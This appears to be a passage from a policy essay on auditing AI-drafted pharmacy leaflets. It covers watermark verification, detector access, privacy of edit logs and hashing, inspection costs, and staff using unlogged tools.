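A watermark search would have missed this leaflet. It had a 1 in 12 chance of being inspected, so it counts as 12 edited leaflets with a wrong dose in the estimated total.

### What outsiders cannot verify

In September 2026, Nemecek and colleagues argued that outsiders could verify neither the companies' assurances about their text watermarks nor users' complaints, because tests of the open-source SynthID-Text do not establish how the deployed versions behave.

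Anyone can inspect Claude's text for hidden characters, and the results so far support Anthropic's statement that there are none. To test how well the deployed watermark survives editing, researchers need Anthropic's detector, preferably one that reports a score. Establishing whether the watermark could identify a customer is harder still, because a company could secretly give each customer a different key and no test of the text would reveal it. An independent auditor would have to examine how the company manages its keys.

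A more immediate problem for a monitoring dataset is that a provider may switch the watermark off where the model has little choice of words. An auditor could then record a signal as absent when the provider never tried to add one. No company discloses whether it switches the watermark off in these cases or how much text this affects.

Nemecek and colleagues propose five remedies. Companies would disclose their settings and release matching outputs with and without the watermark, along with a detector that reports scores. Accredited auditors would examine the keys and the detectors' error rates. Researchers and companies would also need a shared testing protocol and a common way to query every provider's detector.

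Planted tests can make up for some of the information companies withhold. An auditor who has access to the detector but doesn't know the deployed watermark's settings can still measure how often the watermark survives, and monthly tests can show when that rate changes. But if the detector reports only yes or no, the auditor may not notice the watermark weakening until scores start to fall below the threshold.

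Nemecek and colleagues also understate what the Code requires when they write that it specifies none of the missing arrangements. Signatories must make their detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027. They can do this with a common query system, a public marker that identifies the right detector, or a shared detection service. The Code does leave the testing protocol open, since providers may use their own benchmarks until recognised ones emerge.

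### Privacy

A log of drafts and edits may contain patients' details, and it lets an employer examine every change a pharmacist makes. Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers should not process information about who created the content for marking and detection, and should delete other personal data once detection is complete. A pharmacy chain that keeps its own log would have to justify the log under general data protection law.

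WITNESS (2026), commenting on an earlier draft of the Code, proposed that records of the tools, models and operations used be mandatory, and that anything that could identify a person be protected by default. The final Code only encourages providers to keep these records. The proposal would suit a monitoring dataset, which has to show that someone rewrote a leaflet but rarely has to include their name. A code number for each editor would be enough to account for differences between editors. But in a branch with only one pharmacist, the time and place of an edit already identify the person.

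Keeping the full text of only a random tenth of outputs exposes fewer people, but doesn't protect those whose text is in the sample. Deleting the text after a few weeks limits their exposure too, and the auditor can still keep the signal status and inspection result. However, some errors are discovered only after the text is gone. If the chain deletes drafts after 30 days and a patient reports a wrong dose after 90, nobody can check whether the AI or the pharmacist introduced the error.

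Hashing can match versions without storing readable text. Since a single hash of the whole leaflet would change with any edit, the chain would store a separate hash for each five-word sequence and count how many the draft and the final leaflet share. But short phrases are easy to guess, so someone with the stored hashes could hash a patient's name and a likely diagnosis, then look for a match. Adding a secret key prevents outsiders from doing this, but not the staff who hold the key. Like ordinary word matching, hashed matching also misses translations and thorough rewrites. An inspector still needs the readable leaflet to check the dose.

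### Cost

Short log entries take up little storage, so the dataset mainly requires people's time. If an inspector needs ten minutes per leaflet, checking 500 leaflets takes about 83 hours and checking 1,500 takes 250. For a large chain, that is a modest amount of work to get a usable error rate.

However, random inspection is a poor way to find very rare harms. If one edited leaflet in 10,000 contains a potentially fatal error, a sample of 500 has about a 95% chance of containing none. The chain would still need complaints and surviving records to find such cases.

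### Unlogged tools and changed behaviour

If a pharmacist runs an open model on a personal laptop, the chain's log has no record of it, and the text may have no watermark. The chain can still measure the overall error rate by sampling from all the leaflets that patients receive, however they were written. This rate would include errors from unlogged tools, but it would not show how many there were. An anonymous survey could give a rough idea of how common such tools are, if staff answer honestly.

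Announcing a monitoring system can also push people towards unlogged tools. After Anthropic announced its watermark, some users cancelled their subscriptions, and many worried about the quality of Claude's output. In Nemecek and colleagues' tests on two models, the open-source watermark affected prose no more than changing the random seed. On code, the share of correct solutions fell by about 3 percentage points on one model and did not measurably change on the other. People may therefore avoid a monitored tool even when there is little evidence for their worry.

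Monitoring staff in secret would avoid this reaction, but it would make the privacy problem much worse. A better option is to measure the reaction by inspecting 5% of leaflets in some randomly chosen branches and 20% in others. If the heavily inspected branches log fewer AI drafts, staff there may be using AI less or using it outside the log. A survey could help distinguish the two.

That comparison would not show the effect of the log itself, because every branch would have one. To measure the log's effect, the chain could introduce it in randomly chosen branches first and compare their bills for the drafting tool with those of branches that don't have the log yet.
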